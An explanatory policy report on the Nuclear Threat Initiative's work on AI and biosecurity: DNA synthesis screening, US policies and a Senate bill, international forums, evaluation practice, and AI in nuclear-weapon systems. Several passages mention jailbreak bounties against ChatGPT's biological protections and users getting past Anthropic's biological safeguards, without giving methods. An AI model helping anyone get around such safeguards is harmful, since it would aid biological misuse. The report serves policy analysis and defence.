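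Publishing the study was difficult because other scientists need details to check the work, but an attacker could use the same details. Microsoft and IBBIS therefore set up a tiered access system for the data and methods, which Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes. IBBIS controls access to the sensitive material. This extends managed access to a scientific paper and gives IBBIS a role well beyond maintaining software.

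### Could software screen for function instead?

If resemblance to known threats is becoming a less reliable guide, the natural alternative is function-based screening, which predicts what the encoded molecule would do. It would flag a sequence that produces a toxin even if the sequence resembled no known toxin.

But reliable function prediction "remains beyond reach", Feldman, Feldman and Anton write in *Know Your Scientist* (2026). Function also depends on context. A protein may be harmless alone and dangerous only as part of a virus, and a virus that thrives in one species may fail in another. Someone would also have to decide which functions count as dangerous, which is hard because many useful medicines act on the same parts of the body as toxins do. A tool that flagged every protein with a vaguely worrying function would overwhelm a DNA maker's staff with false alarms, and companies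 that already find screening a burden would be the most likely to abandon it.

Feldman and colleagues conclude that safeguards should concentrate on the person, and propose three tiers of identity checks modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. Better customer checks would help against AI-designed sequences because they don't depend on recognising the sequence. They are weaker against a malicious scientist with genuine credentials. Sequence and customer screening therefore cover some of each other's weaknesses, and a company that drops either one loses a good deal of protection.

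Developers of design tools could also make screening easier. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that puts a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. Like the signed design records that NTI has promoted, a watermark could reassure a DNA maker about an unfamiliar order. Until watermarks became common, they would do much less to expose someone who used an unmarked tool, because most honest orders would have no mark either.

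### US policy since 2023

For years the federal government only recommended screening, most recently in the health department's 2023 guidance. In April 2024 the White House science office released a *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* under President Biden's executive order on AI. The framework required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from companies that screened. Companies could choose their own software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and largely vouched for themselves. The Microsoft-led study showed that a company could honestly attest that it screened every order while its software missed redesigned sequences.

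In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of NTI | bio assessed it a week later in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* They consider it a workable system for federally funded science, mainly because officials will now verify what companies do.

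Under the new policy, recipients of federal life sciences money must buy from an "Adherent Supplier". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with a tool that NIST has verified; the 2024 framework set the threshold at 200. Suppliers must also check customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both tools and suppliers with mock attacks. The health department, with the agriculture department, will publish the list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Benchtop machines must block any job that a verified tool has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

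Experts interviewed by *Science* cautiously welcomed the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of that reporting, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University as calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But Endy doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. NTI shares the concern, since the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules apply to new benchtop machines, while many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but does not require it.

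The biggest gap is that private laboratories and companies that take no federal money can still buy from any supplier. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes the policy will push suppliers to screen every customer, and a supplier that sells to both federally funded and other customers may find it simpler to screen them all. A supplier whose customers take no federal money has little reason to screen. According to the policy's preamble, responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. The new rules reduce that disadvantage but don't remove it.

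### The bill in Congress, and the homology objection

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. The bill would regulate the sellers directly and would cover private buyers too.

| | White House policy of November 2026 | S. 3741 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States |
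| How officials check | NIST verifies screening tools and tests tools and suppliers | Audits, and mock attacks at random intervals |
| Main penalty | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | Damages of up to $500,000 for an individual or $750,000 for a company |
| How it could change | A later administration can revise it | Congress would have to amend the law, but the Commerce Department could update its regulations |
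| Position in December 2026 | Phasing in, with full force due in October 2027 | Not enacted |

The bill has influential support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of American DNA makers in an open letter calling for mandatory screening. Regulation would benefit DNA makers that already screen, because their competitors would have to pay for screening too. The bill also makes concessions to industry, such as faster review for universities with a good record, exemptions for clearly harmless products and government help with ambiguous orders.

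The bill has not passed Congress. It went to the Senate commerce committee when it was introduced. NTI wants the bill's sponsors to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and aims for enactment early in the next Congress. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, so supporters would have to reintroduce the text.

Critics also object on technical grounds. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* argues that the bill relies on homology, or resemblance between sequences, which is the method that AI design weakens. The bill's text largely supports this. S. 3741 would require companies to screen for sequences on an official list, and a list lends itself to checking for resemblance. The bill does tell NIST to "research and prototype sequence-to-function models", but these would help officials update the list, not examine each customer's order.

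The bill's other provisions partly answer the critics. Officials could quickly add new sequences to the list on a provisional basis, NIST would write guidelines for judging novel ones, and the Commerce Department would have to review its regulations at least every two years. The drafters also describe screening as a "stopgap" while the government works out a broader strategy. More fundamentally, the function-based screening that the critics prefer is not ready, and no company could reliably comply with a law that required it today. NTI's suggested amendment seems more practical. NIST would test screening tools against AI-designed sequences, so companies would have to meet a performance standard but could adopt better methods as they appear.

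### Rules outside the United States

DNA makers sell across borders, so a determined buyer can get around a strict national law by ordering from abroad. Other governments have moved more slowly towards binding rules. The United Kingdom issued screening guidance in 2024, and *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, an IBBIS presentation (Peresson, 2025), also lists a Gene Technology Bill in New Zealand and the European Union's work on a Biotech Act. An international technical standard for gene synthesis, ISO 20688-2, has a section on biosecurity, but its uptake varies. IBBIS says it is working with officials in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom to ensure that a free tool will satisfy any existing or planned mandate.

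American rules may have more effect abroad than diplomacy. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the US market. S. 3741 would create that incentive because it covers anyone who sells to people in the United States, wherever the seller is based. It would not require companies to screen orders from customers elsewhere, but NTI wants the final law to cover those orders too.

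## What has come of NTI's advice to AI companies and governments, on biology and on nuclear weapons?

Much of what the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) recommended in 2023 has since happened in some form, but it is hard to tell how much happened because of NTI. NTI carried out some of the recommendations itself. Governments and companies also adopted policies that match its advice, though other organisations had often given the same advice. The table separates what NTI did from what governments and companies did for each of the six recommendations Carter and colleagues made in 2023.

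| Recommendation | What NTI did | What others did that matches |
|---|---|---|
| Create an international forum on AI and biology | Launched the AIxBio Global Forum in 2024 | Scientists, officials and company staff take part |
| Make national governance faster and more adaptable | Advised the White House on its AI Action Plan in 2025 | The White House promised a group to monitor AI and biology; Congress has passed no broad AI law |
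| Put existing guardrails into wide use | Convened a working group on how to test models | Leading AI companies test for biological misuse and restrict some features |
| Research new guardrails | Published a study of design tools (2024) and a managed access framework (2026) | Few biological AI tools have any safeguards |
| Strengthen checks where designs become physical | Incubated IBBIS, which released a free DNA screening tool in 2024 | The White House tightened screening for federally funded science in November 2026 |
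| Use AI to prepare for pandemics | Left this out of its main policy requests of 2025 | Anthropic's 2026 policy proposals include ways for society to withstand biological threats |

One document shows other people using the advice: the Global Health Security Agenda's *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). The Agenda is a partnership of nearly 70 countries and many other organisations. In the statement, one of its working groups called for urgent action on all six recommendations, named NTI's report and repeated its wording almost exactly. The advice reached people who work on national health security, but the statement does not commit any government to act.

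In their second and most ambitious recommendation, Carter and colleagues asked governments to streamline rule-making, give authority to non-governmental bodies and try several approaches at once, with expiry dates for experimental ones. The US government has done little of this, and even its new DNA screening policy came more than a year late.

### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI responded most directly to its own report by setting up the forum the report had called for. After a scoping meeting, more than 25 people met online on 10 and 11 April 2024, according to NTI. They included staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants wanted countries without advanced AI to be involved too. One of them said that the benefits of AI will take investment, but "the risks will come for free".

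Two technical groups began work that autumn, one on guardrails for design tools and the other on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations. Their first meetings drew more than 50 experts in total, according to Teran.

The forum has more than 25 members. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page names those who agreed to be listed, including people from Google DeepMind, Twist Bioscience, RAND and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Nobody from Anthropic or OpenAI is on the public list, though either company could have an unlisted member.

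The AIxBio Global Forum issued its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* in July 2025 with the signatures of more than 35 experts, and 43 have now signed. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church, the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. Anjali Gopal of Anthropic also signed, though signing does not imply that an employer agrees. The signatories repeat the main warnings of the 2023 report and add that, without sufficient guardrails, the design of pathogens more dangerous than natural ones "could be feasible within the next few years".

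The statement calls on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to develop governance and technical guardrails together. Despite this warning, it proposes no particular rule or deadline. *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* makes three requests that are more specific, but these are NTI's own and the experts did not sign them. NTI wanted governments and private funders to pay for guardrail research, life science funders to consider biosecurity when they award money, and governments to promote good practices through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. The statement's general wording probably made it easier to get signatures from both Beijing and Washington, but it also lets a government endorse the statement without changing anything.

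NTI took the statement to Geneva in 2025 and held a lunchtime event alongside a working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. The event brought the forum's work to diplomats but was not part of the negotiations.

### How should evaluators compare their results?

Companies and government institutes test AI models for dangerous biological abilities in different ways, so two teams can reach apparently conflicting conclusions about the same model. In 2026 NTI | bio and Concordia AI, with technical input from SecureBio, launched the forum's newest working group to make the results easier to compare. The group's participants come from organisations that develop or run such tests in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

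NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) gives an example of how the same model can get different scores. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. An evaluator who chooses "high" instead of "max" may get a different score, and evaluators do not always report which they used. Search tools, built-in safeguards and the evaluator's skill at drawing out a model's abilities can also change the score.

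Besides uplift studies, evaluators run capability tests, which estimate what a model can do, and safeguard tests, which check whether controls block harmful help. None of these measures biological risk directly. To infer risk from a test score, someone has to specify who might attack, by what route and with what resources, then show that the model removes an obstacle on that route. A low score is reassuring only if the test could have detected the ability and the evaluators made a serious effort to elicit it.

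The group plans to publish a research agenda, a classification of evaluations and a template for reporting results. It will also run an exercise in which participants decide how to respond to the same finding. If they disagree, the exercise should show whether they read the evidence differently or tolerate different levels of risk.

The group's participants may discuss only public information and may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards or biological protocols. NTI does not publish the membership list, and the group will not certify models or advise a company on whether to release one. These rules probably make it possible for Chinese and American evaluators to talk, and they reduce the danger that the meetings spread harmful knowledge. But they restrict the group to what companies choose to publish. If a company omits an important setting from its report, the group can point out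 the omission but cannot ask for the missing data.

### The joint statement with a Chinese association

NTI has also worked with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) through "Track II" talks, which are unofficial discussions between experts. They held one dialogue online in April 2024 and a second in Beijing in November 2025. The Beijing dialogue led to their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, published in February 2026.

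The statement makes seven calls to the international community. The most concrete is for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, in line with each country's laws. NTI and CACDA also want joint assessments of emerging risks, investment in guardrails for AI in biology, shared standards for overseeing research that could be misused, and rules against "mirror life". Mirror organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural living things, and the two organisations say that nobody should create them. They also call for closer cooperation and for training the next generation of biosecurity experts.

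The joint statement focuses on terrorists and other non-state actors. This is sensible for a first agreement, since both governments have reason to fear them, but it leaves out the harder question of what each country suspects the other's laboratories of doing. Neither government signed the statement. The White House issued a stricter screening policy nine months later, but that policy cannot be credited to the statement, because an executive order had required a new one since May 2025, before the Beijing meeting.

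### Did NTI shape the companies' safeguards?

Leading AI companies now follow much of NTI's third recommendation. By March 2025 many had published safety frameworks that commit them to test their models for dangerous biological abilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025). Most also publish information about this testing when they release a model, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI has run competitions to break its safeguards, and the latest offers up to $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets around ChatGPT's biological protections.

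Companies also restrict who can use their strongest biological features, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in drug development. But according to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), the company does not give general users of its most capable model access to protein design and other research biology.

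There is little evidence that these safeguards came from NTI. Carter and colleagues wrote in 2023 that leading LLM developers had already committed to reducing biosecurity risks, and that many were training models to refuse certain requests. Their report drew on interviews with staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so NTI was then partly learning from the companies and recommending that others copy them. Company staff have since attended NTI's meetings and may well have brought ideas back to their companies, but none of the company policies described here credits NTI.

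NTI does not claim credit either. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some users had got around its biological safeguards, including controls meant to keep out people in certain regions. David Stiefel, a director at NTI | bio, responded in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that he found it encouraging that Anthropic had detected and stopped the activity. He thought the report gave "clear evidence" that some people will try to misuse AI.

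The evidence is weaker for biology. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic described the users as "working scientists" and did not assert that they meant harm. One was studying how H5N1 influenza adapts to mammals, which both a vaccine researcher and an attacker might want to understand. The cases show that determined users can get past the controls for a while, but not how often this happens, because Anthropic can report only the users it caught.

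### What NTI asked of the White House, and what it got

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. In March, Carter, Teran and two members of NTI's staff submitted four requests on NTI's behalf in *Public Comment*. They presented safeguards as good for American competitiveness as well as for security. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, included a section headed "Invest in Biosecurity".

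| NTI's request | The Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the DNA screening framework and update it every two years | Federally funded institutions must use suppliers that screen, with enforcement in place of voluntary attestation; suppliers should share data to spot malicious customers |
| Elevate the US AI Safety Institute | The institute's successor, CAISI, leads tests of advanced models for national security risks |
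| Fund research on guardrails for biological AI tools and AI agents | No direct counterpart in the biosecurity section |
| Lead international work on AI safety and DNA screening | No direct counterpart in the biosecurity section |

NTI therefore got most of what it wanted on its first two requests, and in one respect it got more. Data sharing between suppliers would help against "split ordering", in which a customer buys harmless-looking fragments from several companies and joins them. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that the 2024 framework had not fully dealt with this problem.

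The match is still weak evidence of NTI's influence. *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also asked for DNA screening and government testing of biological risks. The center also points out that the plan's screening provisions mirror an executive order from May 2025. Any influence NTI did have might be invisible, because its submission allowed the government to reuse the contents without attribution. The two requests more distinctive to NTI's own research, on guardrails for biological tools and on international leadership, fared worse.

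### The research policy of July 2026

The same executive order led to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the White House released on 28 July 2026. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. An independent body must review any project that might produce such a result before an agency can fund it. Scientists who fail to recognise and report a dangerous result can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

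The policy covers a scientist who plans to make, in a laboratory, a dangerous virus that an AI model designed. A scientist who just trains the model, or uses it to design the virus on a computer, is covered only if the work involves a foreign country, institution or person "of concern". The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI and biology.

This makes some sense, since a design can't hurt anyone until someone builds it, and a ban on computational work could stop a great deal of useful research. But it leaves a gap that NTI has spent three years trying to fill. A federally funded laboratory could develop a powerful design tool and publish the weights without breaking this policy, and people who don't depend on federal funding could then download it. NTI's second recommendation was to track the technology and quickly adjust the rules in response. The monitoring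 group resembles the first part of that recommendation, but the policy gives it no power to adjust the rules.

Critics also say the policy goes too far on laboratory work. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but argues that shutting down some of the broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

### Voluntary promises and missing red lines

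The companies' safeguards remain mostly voluntary in the United States. On 6 October 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi (2026) objects in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that the accord largely leaves companies to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

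Panjabi wants governments to agree in advance on what evidence should lead to what action. In 2023 his team learned that H5N1 had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The team had already decided that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency, and they found no evidence of it, so they did not alert the president. One trigger he proposes for AI is evidence that someone without advanced expertise used a model to solve experimental problems that once needed an expert.

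This is a fair criticism of NTI's work as well as the companies'. NTI's evaluation group will study how organisations set thresholds, but it will not set any. But Panjabi's own triggers need more work. His response to the trigger about non-experts is independent testing of models before release, yet without such testing nobody is likely to notice that the trigger has been met, so some of his responses would have to be in place before their triggers are met.

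Another objection, which Carter and colleagues recorded themselves in 2023, is that safety rules may help the largest companies. A few of their experts pointed out that government requirements could serve the commercial interests of large LLM developers, while academics and small companies would probably find guardrails for specialised biological tools burdensome. A company with thousands of staff can pay for evaluations and identity checks much more easily than a university group.

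The companies' recent lobbying offers some support for this suspicion. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the June 2026 letter calling for mandatory DNA screening. The costs of screening fall mainly on DNA makers and their customers. But Anthropic also proposed in June that developers of the most advanced models should have to test them, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. That would impose costs on Anthropic too, though smaller rivals might find them harder to bear.

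The objection seems strongest against uniform rules. NTI's managed access framework leaves low-risk tools open, which would spare small developers much of the burden, but only if funders help pay for the rest.

### AI in nuclear-weapon systems

NTI has published much less on AI and nuclear weapons. Its main publication on the subject is a 2021 paper by Jill Hruby and M. Nina Miller, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*. That year Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, became head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile.

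The paper covers AI in command and control systems, which warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders, and in autonomous vehicles that could deliver a nuclear weapon. AI could give leaders more time to decide by processing warning data faster. But it could also fail in unfamiliar conditions, and there is almost no data from real nuclear attacks for training or testing it.

Hruby and Miller recommend that nuclear-armed states first research low-risk technical approaches and fail-safe procedures, and publish the results where security allows. They also want these states to declare what role human operators will keep, or what limits they will place on AI, and to discuss shared norms or bans.

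Some governments have since made such declarations. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Both match the advice, but many other experts had also called for human control. The 2022 promise is broader because it also covers the information that reaches the president. A human making the final decision offers limited protection if a faulty AI system has falsely reported an attack. Testing is harder to promise convincingly, since no state is likely to let a rival inspect its command systems.

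More recently, NTI has treated AI and nuclear weapons together mainly as a reason to cooperate with China. It commissioned a YouGov poll with ReThink Media and reports that nearly 80 percent of registered US voters said working with China on nuclear, AI and bioterrorism risks was in the national security interest. The question was about cooperation in general, so it did not measure voters' views on AI in nuclear command.
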